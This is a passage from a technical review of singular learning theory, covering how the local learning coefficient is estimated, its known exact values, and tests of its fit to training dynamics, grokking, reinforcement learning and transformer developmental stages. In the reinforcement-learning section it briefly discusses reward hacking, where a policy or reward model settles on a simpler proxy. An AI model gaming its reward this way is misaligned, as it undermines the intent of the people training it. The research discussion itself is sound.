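Theory doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate, so its accuracy has to be tested by experiment. Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded parameter space and exact sampling. Lau and colleagues replaced the hard boundary with the pull toward w*, and they only conjecture that this leaves λ unchanged for suitable γ. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume, roughly, that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for a linear network with N ≥ 2 layers, because its loss is a polynomial of degree 2N.

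Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested the effect of small batches. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, SGLD with batches of 32 gave nearly the same estimates as MALA for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. They also rescaled the weights of adjacent layers in a network without changing its output, and the estimate stayed the same as the scaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. But they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand to compensate, which requires knowing the symmetry in advance.

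These tests show only that the estimates are consistent, because nobody knew the true LLC of either network. To compare estimates with known values, researchers use deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices to compute f(x) = W_N⋯W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many different series of matrices produce it, so the loss landscape is highly degenerate. The smallest example is the model f(x) = uvx. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the lowest LLC among the global minima of such a network.

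Furman and Lau, and then Lau and colleagues, compared the estimator with this formula on 545 randomly generated networks, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, even when SGD had to find the minimum first, as in real training. Both papers plot the relative errors without stating an average, and in some further runs the chain diverged and gave no estimate. Hitchcock and Hoogland later pointed out that the formula gives the LLC at the most degenerate minima, while the estimator started from randomly chosen ones, so the "true" value was only a lower bound on the LLC at those starting points.

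Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this by constructing minima whose exact LLC they could compute, and used them to compare five samplers. Two of the samplers, RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD, take smaller steps for parameters with larger recent gradients.

At the most degenerate minima of networks with 10 million parameters, every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. But a significant fraction of the plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. The adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. This remained true up to 100 million parameters, although their advantage was smaller at that size.

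The results differed at less degenerate minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could test only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters because computing the exact values becomes infeasible beyond that. SGLD was accurate at these minima but gave values that were too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers gave values that were systematically too high at the less degenerate minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Two samplers that use momentum did best overall in networks of this size. Because degeneracy changes during training, a sampler whose bias depends on degeneracy can distort the size of the change. The comparison also used the step size that had given each sampler its best average accuracy, which can't be chosen without knowing the exact values.

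Deep linear networks leave one important kind of degeneracy untested. Their LLC is always half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the set of minima. For u²v², the minima form lines in a plane, so the difference is 1 and the LLC is 1/2. In general, this rule gives only an upper bound. The loss w⁴ has a single minimum on a line, so the rule gives 1/2, but the true LLC is 1/4 because the loss rises so slowly near the minimum. Accuracy on deep linear networks is therefore good evidence that samplers can detect directions in which the loss stays constant, but much weaker evidence that they can detect minima like that of w⁴.

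### Other exact values and bounds

For most networks, computing the exact LLC means resolving the singularities of the loss, a hard problem in algebraic geometry. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) covers deep linear networks and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons (which output zero unless their input is positive). It also lists exact values or bounds for several older statistical models, including restricted Boltzmann machines and mixtures of normal distributions. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial loss in two parameters with rational coefficients. The algorithm could supply test cases like w⁴, and the paper suggests using its exact values to calibrate samplers.

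*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on the coefficient for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function such as swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)). The bound applies when a network has more neurons than the data require. Each necessary neuron adds half its number of weights to the bound, as in a regular model. The spare neurons' contribution follows a rule that Kurumadani compares to shopping on a budget.

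For a network with one input, one output and 13 swish neurons, where three neurons would be enough, the LLC is at most 4.75 at the point where all the spare neurons' weights are zero, whereas half the parameter count is 13. The three necessary neurons have two weights each and contribute 3 to this bound. To find the spare neurons' contribution, we allot their ten incoming weights to the nonzero terms in the power series of swish, which have order 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Each term takes as many weights as its order, so the first three terms take 7 and the remaining 3 weights cover half of the fourth. Each term adds 1/2 to the bound, so these three and a half terms add 1.75.

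Kurumadani's upper bound on the LLC matches the known values for networks with one input, but it is sometimes higher than the true LLC when there are two or more inputs. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound for very wide networks that grows in proportion to H^(M/(M+1)), where H is the number of neurons and M is the number of inputs. With one input, making the network four times as wide only doubles this bound.

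No comparable result exists for transformers, so researchers who apply the estimator to a language model, or to one component of it, still have no exact value to compare with. Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that nobody had calculated the learning coefficient of any deep nonlinear network, and that mathematicians would have to make substantial progress before anyone could determine whether the estimator is accurate for such networks.

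### Signs of a bad estimate

The most obvious sign of a faulty estimate is a negative number, since a true LLC cannot be negative. As *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a negative estimate means many of the chain's samples had a lower loss than the checkpoint, so the checkpoint was not a minimum. Such checkpoints are common, because training usually stops before reaching a minimum.

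Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the size of this effect. If the loss has a constant slope g in some direction, the sampler drifts downhill until the pull stops it, which changes the estimate by −(nβ)²g²/γ. At nβ = 100 and γ = 1, a slope of 0.01 in the flat direction of the worked example would lower the estimate by 1, from 0.745 to −0.255. At nβ = 10,000, it would lower the estimate by 10,000, if the slope continued that far. This setting gave a nearly perfect estimate at a minimum, but it gives a useless one slightly away from it. Raising γ to 10 at nβ = 100 reduces the effect of the slope to −0.1, but it also lowers the rest of the estimate from 0.745 to 0.5.

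A positive estimate can also be wrong. In the same example, a slope of 0.005 would give 0.495, which looks plausible. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ to remove negative estimates, but warn that each can stop the sampler from exploring properly. These changes could therefore produce a positive estimate that is still wrong.

One alternative doesn't use the checkpoint's loss. It multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)², which also gives λ in the limit. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so this method doesn't require the loss at the bottom of the valley. But a slope raises this estimate by as much as it lowers the usual one. The variance also includes noise from the random batches, which Cai removes by measuring the loss several times at each point. In five small networks trained on images of digits, this noise made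 up 77.5% of the variance midway through training. In all five, the corrected measure fell and then rose, while the uncorrected one kept falling during the rise.

Furman and Lau tried another workaround. They replaced the training labels with the network's own current outputs, which makes the checkpoint a minimum by construction. The drawback is that the estimate then describes the landscape around the function the network currently computes, not the landscape of the task it is learning.

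During sampling, the loss should level off after the burn-in. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift can mean the estimate is much too low. The estimate should also stay roughly the same over a range of step sizes. When Hitchcock and Hoogland tested this on a small language model, the adaptive sampler RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over a range of step sizes and failed visibly when the steps were too large, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also uses an adaptive, preconditioned sampler, and notes that its estimates approximate the true LLC only near a local minimum.

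### Absolute values and rankings

Repeated estimates agree well. Lau and colleagues trained the digit classifier 80 times with each of two optimizers and always got an LLC on the order of 1,000, a tiny fraction of its 1.9 million parameters. Estimates also varied very little across ten training runs of a small language model. But runs with the same settings share the same bias. With 60,000 training images and γ = 100, the quadratic formula implies that any direction in the digit classifier with a curvature below about 0.02 adds less than half of what it should to the estimate. The true LLC could therefore be far above 1,000 even though the estimates agree.

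Lau and colleagues accept that their values for ResNet18 cannot be calibrated, so they rely on comparisons between estimates that use the same sampler settings. They found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and better accuracy on test images. Comparisons are easier to get right than absolute values because a bias that affects every estimate equally leaves their order unchanged. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested this by counting how often a sampler put two networks in the correct order. With the adaptive samplers, the order became reliable at smaller step sizes than the values did.

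Rankings can still be wrong when networks differ in curvature. Suppose one network has two directions with curvature 1, and another has four with curvature 0.001. Their true LLCs are 1 and 2. At nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the estimates are 0.99 and 0.18, which reverses the order. At nβ = 10,000, they are 1.00 and 1.82, in the right order. The ResNet18 result could reflect the same error, since a higher learning rate that lowered curvature without changing the true LLC would also reduce the estimate.

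A ranking is therefore more trustworthy if it stays the same when the scale changes. Cai repeated the digit experiment at four localization strengths, and the fall and later rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and strength.

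## Does ordinary training follow the Bayesian account?

The free-energy formula describes how a posterior changes as the number of examples grows. Ordinary training starts from one random setting of the parameters and takes gradient steps, often on a dataset whose size stays fixed. Watanabe's theorems do not include gradient steps, learning rates or starting points.

The theorems could still help explain training if gradient descent lingers near the solutions that dominate the posterior and leaves them in the same order. To predict when it leaves, researchers would also need a rule for converting training steps into an effective number of examples, but nobody has derived one.

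Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling can behave differently on the loss u²v². When gradient descent takes very small steps, u² and v² both fall at the rate 4u²v², so u² − v² never changes. A run that starts at u = 2, v = 1 therefore ends at u ≈ 1.73, v = 0. The posterior puts more weight near u = v = 0, where the two lines of minima cross, but a run gets there only if u and v start equal in size. Noise in the steps can move a run along these lines, so SGD may resemble sampling more closely than exact gradient descent does. Experiments are needed to measure how close the resemblance is.

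### Polygons in a small autoencoder

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared ordinary training with the Bayesian account in a network small enough to analyze exactly. The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. It compresses six inputs into two hidden units and computes f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Only one input is nonzero at a time. W has a column of two numbers for each input, so one can draw the network as six arrows in a plane. At the most important solutions, the tips of the arrows in use form a regular polygon.

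The network has 18 parameters. In the hexagon, only one of them is free, because rotating the whole picture changes nothing, so the LLC is 17/2. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias (the constant added to that output) are also free, which lowers the LLC by 3/2.

| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

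Chen and colleagues used the free-energy formula to predict that the posterior would move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. They then sampled the posterior for ten datasets of each size and found the move between 600 and 700. They could not classify the samples reliably below 400 examples. This is a real success for the formula with a modest number of examples, but it concerns Bayesian learning in a network of 18 parameters.

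Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started some runs near a four-sided solution so that training would pass through several high-loss solutions, and started 400 others from posterior samples. The loss curves had plateaus at the values they had calculated for the known solutions, and the estimated LLC rose at every transition they recorded. Some estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative, so only the order of the estimates is informative.

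But SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. The lowest-loss solution in the listed transitions is the pentagon with a positive sixth bias. The hexagon has the same LLC and a lower loss, so the formula's leading terms favor it at every n. SGD therefore stopped at a solution where the posterior should not concentrate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by high loss, or that the move may be very unlikely at any given step.

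They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever training moves from one solution to another, there should be a posterior transition between the same two solutions, though the reverse need not hold. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two of the recorded transitions, where it was inconclusive. Even if the hypothesis is true, it only limits which moves are possible and doesn't predict which of them a run will make, or when.

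### A solution that appears and then fades

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll and colleagues) studies a larger network with two well-understood solutions. A transformer reads 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise, and predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The weights, called a task, come from a fixed set of M tasks. The network can memorize the M tasks and work out which one applies, or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that works for any task. Memorizing is more accurate on the training tasks, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

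The study trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on up to 32,768 tasks, and trained one more on an unlimited supply of tasks. With 128 tasks or fewer, the trained networks behaved like the memorizing solution. With 362 or more, they behaved like ridge regression. Between 16 and 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose.

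Other researchers had already noticed this detour, so the explanation came after the fact. Carroll and colleagues attributed it to a changing tradeoff that favors ridge regression early because it is simpler and memorizing later because it is more accurate. They could check this explanation because it implies that the LLC of the memorizing solution should rise with M and overtake that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour begins. Their estimates did so, but unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks had memorized imperfectly.

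The evidence is less direct than for the autoencoder, because nobody knows the exact LLC of either solution. Carroll and colleagues also compared finished networks, using those trained on many tasks to represent the ridge solution that the other networks had only passed through during training.

On the Bayesian account, the posterior should eventually move from ridge regression to memorizing the training tasks, because memorizing is at least slightly more accurate for any finite number of tasks M. But the networks trained on 362 or more tasks never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why. They consider limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the network's ability to change, and a real difference between training and Bayesian learning.

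### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, but its performance on unseen ones improves only much later, and suddenly. The simple Bayesian account has difficulty explaining this delay. The early and late solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so the formula's leading terms favor the one with the lower LLC throughout training. The dataset also stays the same size, so the delay can't be attributed to added data.

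Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the time between memorizing and generalizing. Lakkapragada hypothesized that it depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two states, just as the rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on the height of the energy barrier that molecules have to cross.

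The test trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs, and only 168 grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the waiting time fell as the free-energy difference rose, but the fit was weak. Lakkapragada counted the slope as consistent with the hypothesis. However, the paper's definitions give the free-energy difference conflicting signs, so it is unclear which slope would have counted against the hypothesis. Lakkapragada called a second test, on 60 toy autoencoders, inconclusive. Its slope had the opposite sign to the first test's, and the sign flipped when Lakkapragada changed the method for detecting transitions.

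A deeper problem with the hypothesis is that the chemical law depends on the height of the barrier between two states, whereas Lakkapragada used the difference between the states. That difference does not determine the barrier's height. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work.

Another of Lakkapragada's explanations is wrong. Polynomial regression is a regular model, so its LLC should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower. Lakkapragada attributed this to different polynomials coinciding when the inputs are limited to an interval, but two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients. The estimator's limited resolution is a likelier cause. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, high powers of x are tiny, so their coefficients hardly affect the loss and the sampler can vary them almost freely.

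In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues tracked the LLC through grokking in 100 runs of a two-layer network that also learned addition modulo 53. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated LLC rose to a peak, then declined while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed, even though the estimates used only the training data.

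Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, an older, simpler measure that adds up the loss's curvature in every direction. The two curves matched closely until the end of grokking, so the LLC gave little information beyond the trace during the transition. Afterwards, the LLC kept falling until it levelled off, while the trace rose. They think that weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, was still simplifying the solution while the loss grew steeper in the remaining directions.

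Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC of each solution. For a network with K hidden neurons learning addition modulo p, the LLC is at most pK/2 for the memorizing solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for the generalizing one. In their main test of the formulas, the final LLC grew linearly with both p and K. The growth with K counts against the idea that a wide network learns the same solution as a narrow one and leaves the extra neurons unused.

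But the formulas don't show that generalizing has the lower LLC. For the 1,024-neuron network in the 100 runs, they give at most 27,136 for memorizing and 80,896 for generalizing. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula holds the first layer fixed. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower the generalizing number. That number would fall below the memorizing one if the network used fewer than about 344. So the evidence that generalizing is simpler comes from the measurements. Cullen and colleagues use the theory to rank the solutions. They don't claim that it explains the delay, which they treat as a matter of the optimizer's dynamics.

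### From loss to regret

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where the source of the data shifts as the model changes. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy. The paper replaced the loss with the regret G(w), which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward of the policy with parameters w.

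An example is now a trajectory τ, the record of one episode. Earlier versions of the policy generated the trajectories, so each one has to be reweighted by how likely the policy under consideration would be to produce it:

Gₙ(w) = (1/n) · Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_{wᵢ}(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ).

Here q_w(τ) is the probability of the trajectory τ under w, wᵢ is the policy that generated τᵢ, and g(τ) is the best expected reward minus the reward of τ. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving only the policies' action probabilities. A generalized posterior weights each w in proportion to φ(w)·exp(−n·Gₙ(w)).

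Elliott and colleagues proved that the free-energy formula holds for this posterior, with regret in place of loss. Their main assumption is that no possible trajectory earns more than the best expected reward from its starting state. This is true if the environment is deterministic and the model can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail in a game of chance, where a lucky episode can earn more than the best expected reward. At suboptimal solutions, which is where training pauses, the theorem needs a further condition on the variance that must be checked separately. The theorem also assumes that the policies that gathered the data were fixed in advance, whereas in real training each policy depends on the data before it.

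One test of the prediction that regret falls while the LLC rises used a simulated grid where a mouse looks for cheese. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and at a random place in the rest. The network, which had 15 convolutional layers, passed through three policies. It first moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner, eating the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average LLC estimates for these policies were 28, 126 and 329, in that order, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85.

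These numbers support the predicted order of the policies, but the settings were chosen because most runs showed both transitions. At some other settings, the network skipped the corner-seeking policy. In the last phase, the LLC declined slowly while the policy hardly changed, so the network's representation of the same behavior was apparently becoming simpler.

Reinforcement learning now shapes much of what frontier models do, so a theory meant for alignment has to cover it. The extension also suggests how a bad policy could persist. The posterior puts more weight on a simpler policy with higher regret whenever its LLC is lower by more than n/log n times the difference in regret. The corner-seeking mouse resembles the agent that moved right instead of fetching the coin. Had training stopped after 2,000 steps, the mouse would have looked competent whenever the cheese was in the corner. Elliott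 and colleagues suggest that reward hacking in language models may have a similar cause, since a reward model can learn a simple rule such as "longer answers are better" instead of a complex notion of quality. They haven't tested this on a language model.

### The case against the analogy

In all of these experiments except grokking, training moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. Bayesian learning predicts that order, but so does a rival account that involves no posterior. Gradient descent slows near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but still falls in some directions, and speeds up again as it moves away. Theorists have shown that, in deep linear networks, this makes training learn the strongest components of the data first and add weaker ones later. The loss then falls in steps while complexity rises in steps, as in the Bayesian account. Observing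 this pattern in the loss and the LLC therefore can't show which explanation is correct, whether in toy networks or in small language models.

Timing can test whether training follows the Bayesian account. For this comparison, Elliott and colleagues count each trajectory used so far as one example. The corner-seeking mouse moves only up and left, so it misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes, for a regret of roughly 0.37. Its LLC is about 203 lower than the optimal policy's. By the free-energy formula, a Bayesian learner would switch to the optimal policy after about 4,600 trajectories, less than half of one training batch. The network was still seeking the corner after 2,000 batches, or about 19 million trajectories.

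Errors in the LLC estimates can hardly explain this. If the true difference were a hundred times larger, the predicted switch would still come at about 740,000 trajectories. Dividing n by a suitable constant would make the predicted and observed times agree, but the timing would then be fitted rather than predicted. Elliott and colleagues did find a formula that fits the time of the first transition very well, but it doesn't involve the LLC. It uses only two settings of the task: how often the cheese appears at random and how heavily later rewards are discounted.

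*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) tries to build the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning into the theory. It models late SGD as diffusion through a porous material, so a run can spread only into the low-loss regions it can reach. In this model, the long-run distribution of the parameters is a tempered posterior, with an effective temperature that differs from the Bayesian one and depends on the LLC and a length scale ξ.

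Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks with SGD to separate two crescent-shaped sets of points, then compared the solutions with posterior samples drawn using SGLD. The SGD runs ended in one cluster of solutions more often than the posterior samples did. After the correction, the two distributions nearly coincided. But they chose the correction's parameter, ξ, by looking at how well different values fitted, so some of the agreement is a result of that choice.

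Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested larger language and image models, but these tests provide less evidence about the LLC than they seem to. The theory requires the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly a training run spreads, to be no larger than the LLC. They calculated the spectral dimension as twice the LLC times the exponent at which the weights' displacement grows with time. The LLC therefore cancels, and the requirement only means that the displacement grows no faster than in a random walk.

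### Momentum, Adam, weight decay and schedules

The Bayesian posterior depends on the data, the model and the prior, but not on learning rate, batch size or momentum. Lau and colleagues found that these three training settings all affected the LLC estimates for ResNet18. Training loss reached zero in most of those runs, so the settings changed which of many zero-loss solutions SGD found. This fits a general preference for degenerate solutions, but the strength of that preference depends on the optimizer.

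Laboratories mostly use Adam or its variants, which divide each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) calculates how this affects timing when a network learns to write a matrix as a product of others. Suppose a two-layer network starts with a component of strength s that the data don't require. To shrink it to strength δ, gradient descent takes time (1/δ − 1/s)/2, while sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, takes √s − √δ. Reducing δ from 0.0001 to 0.000001 makes the first time about a hundred times longer and the second about 1% longer. The loss landscape and every LLC in it are the same for both optimizers, so the LLC alone cannot determine how long a network takes to simplify.

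Elliott and colleagues' mouse experiment also offers some encouraging evidence. They describe it as a test of SGD, but their list of settings gives Adam, so the predicted order of policies appeared under an optimizer that the usual arguments for the analogy don't cover. Hennick and De Baerdemacker exclude Adam from their theory because the rate at which it spreads can change during training.

Weight decay makes the LLC harder to interpret. In the Bayesian account, a preference for small weights belongs in the prior, which affects only the constant term of the free energy. Engineers often add (η/2)·‖w‖² to the average loss instead, where η sets the strength of the decay, so the penalty grows with n as the rest of the loss does. This can remove degeneracy. For example, the loss u²v² has an LLC of 1/2, but u²v² + (η/2)(u² + v²) has a single bowl-shaped minimum and an LLC of 1 for any positive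 η. An LLC calculated without the penalty therefore describes a different loss from the one the optimizer minimizes.

AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shrinks the weights directly rather than through the gradient. According to *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), it can therefore settle at a point where the loss still has a slope, which can make an LLC estimate negative. According to *A Polyak-Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam with Momentum* (2026), the spread of the parameters around their limit depends on how the optimizer rescales each step under this kind of decay, but not under ordinary decay in the theorem's setting.

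A decay strength that works in one version may also fail in the other. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) proves, for a simple network, that ordinary decay can stall Adam near its starting point at strengths far below those AdamW tolerates.

The Bayesian account has the least evidence for training with a learning-rate schedule. Laboratories usually lower the learning rate during training, which reduces the noise in each step, so the temperature of any posterior that matched the training would keep changing. Hennick and De Baerdemacker report that their diffusion law fitted image models fine-tuned with an adaptive optimizer and then with SGD at a low learning rate, but that law describes how far the weights move, not which solutions they reach. The mouse experiment used a constant learning rate.

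## Developmental stages found in small transformers

Researchers can estimate the LLC during an ordinary training run without first proving that the run follows the posterior. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They divided each run into stages at the points where the LLC curve was flat, then looked for changes in the network that matched the stages. They found a match, which Barez and colleagues call the central empirical result of developmental interpretability.

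### From an LLC curve to stages

1. Estimate the LLC at many checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues used the same random numbers at each one, which makes the curve less noisy.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a standard smoothing method.
3. Compute the slope of the curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on.
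4. Mark a stage boundary wherever the slope is zero.
5. Look for changes in the network's structure and behavior that match the stages.

The slope is zero at a peak or a trough, but it may only come close to zero where a curve levels off and then continues in the same direction. Hoogland and colleagues therefore set a tolerance and mark the flattest point within it. They acknowledge that the boundaries are sensitive to this tolerance, checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, and whether one uses steps or log steps. Once a researcher has fixed these choices, finding the boundaries takes no further judgment.

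Boundaries at peaks and troughs are more robust than those where the curve only levels off. The slope against log t is t times the slope against t, so a given curve's peaks and troughs come at the same steps on either scale. But a stricter tolerance can remove a boundary where the curve only levels off. Each of the two runs has one peak, one trough and two boundaries of this less robust kind.

### The language model

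The language model was an attention-only transformer with two layers, eight heads per layer and about 3.4 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues modeled it on networks that Catherine Olsson and colleagues had studied in 2022, and trained it for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens of text, using AdamW with a constant learning rate. Training took about 6 GPU-hours, while estimating the LLC across the checkpoints took about 200.

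| Training steps | Estimated LLC | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Rises | Learns which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| 900–6,500 | Rises | Starts to use token positions; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Two second-layer heads become induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | Rises | None |

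Several measurements change at about 900 steps. Hoogland and colleagues found that the model's predictions matched the frequencies of token pairs in the training text most closely near this boundary. Setting the model's information about token positions to zero made almost no difference before 900 steps but raised the loss afterward. The model then improved at predicting words that its tokenizer splits into several pieces, such as "L/in/ux" and "P/y/th/on".

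The next two boundaries concern induction heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) defines these heads by their copying behavior. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. For example, the model's tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Once the name has appeared, an induction head makes "urs" more likely after the next "D".

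This takes two heads in successive layers. A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it. At the second "D", the induction head attends to the position whose record matches "D" and copies the token there, "urs". Olsson and colleagues had reported that such heads emerge abruptly during training and argued that they are the main source of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Hoogland and colleagues measured this ability as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, and found that it improved as the induction heads formed.

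However, the induction circuit formed over more than one stage. Before 6,500 steps, some first-layer heads had begun to attend more to the previous token, and the heads that would make up the circuit had begun to work together. The boundary at 8,500 steps falls in the middle of the circuit's formation.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer version. It learned bigrams and started to use positions at step 900, where its LLC curve also had a boundary. This is good evidence that the boundary marks a real change in the model. But the curve also had an earlier boundary, followed by a fall in the LLC between about 400 and 900 steps, which they did not investigate closely.

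### The regression transformer

The other network had 51,717 parameters and learned in-context linear regression, the task that Carroll and colleagues later used. Each sequence contained eight pairs (x, y), where x was a list of four numbers, and the weights relating y to x were new in every sequence. Training lasted 500,000 steps.

| Training steps | Estimated LLC | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
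| 0–1,000 | Rises | Learns to predict roughly zero, the best guess without the earlier pairs |
| 1,000–40,000 | Rises | Learns to use the earlier pairs |
| 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the last normalization layer go to zero |
| 126,000–320,000 | Falls | The same collapse spreads to earlier normalization layers |
| 320,000–500,000 | Rises | None |

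Before a token's vector enters the next block, a normalization layer rescales it and multiplies each number in it by a learned weight. If that weight is near zero, the number has almost no effect on what the block computes. By the end of training, the network was computing its predictions from only a few of the 64 numbers in each vector.

The boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps are visible in the loss curve, so the LLC isn't needed to find them. The worsening on large inputs is more interesting because the training loss alone would not have revealed it, since the loss on typical inputs kept improving at the same time.

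### How strong is the match?

The project's 2024 blog post, *stagewise development in neural networks*, described the stages as validating "a major prediction of SLT". The 2025 journal version calls the evidence only suggestive, presents the two networks as case studies rather than universal patterns, and leaves causation to future work.

Singular learning theory did not predict how many stages there would be, when they would occur or what the networks would learn in each. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then looked for an interpretation, and they already knew about induction heads. As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the evidence for the local learning coefficient (LLC) as largely retrospective, and wrote that nobody had yet shown they could predict a transition before it occurred.

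A search for changes that match stage boundaries will often succeed by chance. If the measured curves had ten turning points, scattered at random on a logarithmic scale between steps 100 and 50,000, each boundary would have about a 53% chance of lying within a factor of 1.25 of one. On average, about two of the language model's four boundaries would then have a match. With twenty turning points, about three would.

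Ten turning points is a realistic number. For the regression transformer alone, Hoogland and colleagues tracked the size of its predictions, two versions of in-context learning, performance on unusual inputs and unusual tasks, and the weights and attention patterns of many components. They also had more freedom than the calculation allows, because they counted changes that happened anywhere within a stage, and every change falls within some stage wherever the boundaries are.

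Nobody appears to have measured how often such matches arise by chance. One could test this by asking people who have not seen the LLC curve to mark the important changes in the other measurements, then comparing their marks with the real boundaries and with randomly placed ones. In the 2024 version, Hoogland and colleagues also used a second method, which followed the network's outputs through a space of a few dimensions and looked for sharp turns. They considered a similar problem with this method, warning in the post that a random walk produces curves of a similar shape. The journal version omits the method.

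There is some evidence against pure chance, since the search could fail and found nothing for the last stage of either network. Hoogland and colleagues also repeated each run with five random seeds. All five language models had the same first four stages, and in three of them the last stage split in two. All five regression transformers had the same five stages, with very little variation. So the boundaries are real features of the LLC curves, not sampling noise.

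But repeated runs do little to test the interpretation. If every run has a boundary near 8,500 steps and forms induction heads at about that time, a coincidence in the first run will recur in the others. A better test would be to change when or whether induction heads form and check whether the LLC boundaries change too.

Aoyama and colleagues trained language models on text in which they controlled how often pairs of tokens repeated. Less repetition produced weaker induction heads, and at the lowest level none formed. If the LLC curve of a model without induction heads still had its peak near 6,500 steps and its trough near 8,500, induction heads could not explain the peak and trough.

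They also found a formula for when induction heads form. With batches of B sequences, each C tokens long, the number of training steps is about

573,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

The formula uses only settings known before training, and model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This is the kind of forecast that LLC research lacks, although Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to observed runs.

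However, the formula does not fit Hoogland and colleagues' model. With B = 100 and C = 1,024, it gives about 1,400 steps, but the induction heads formed between 8,500 and 17,000 steps. One possible reason is vocabulary size, which Aoyama and colleagues expect to affect the timing. The models in their main experiments had vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, while this model had a vocabulary of 5,000.

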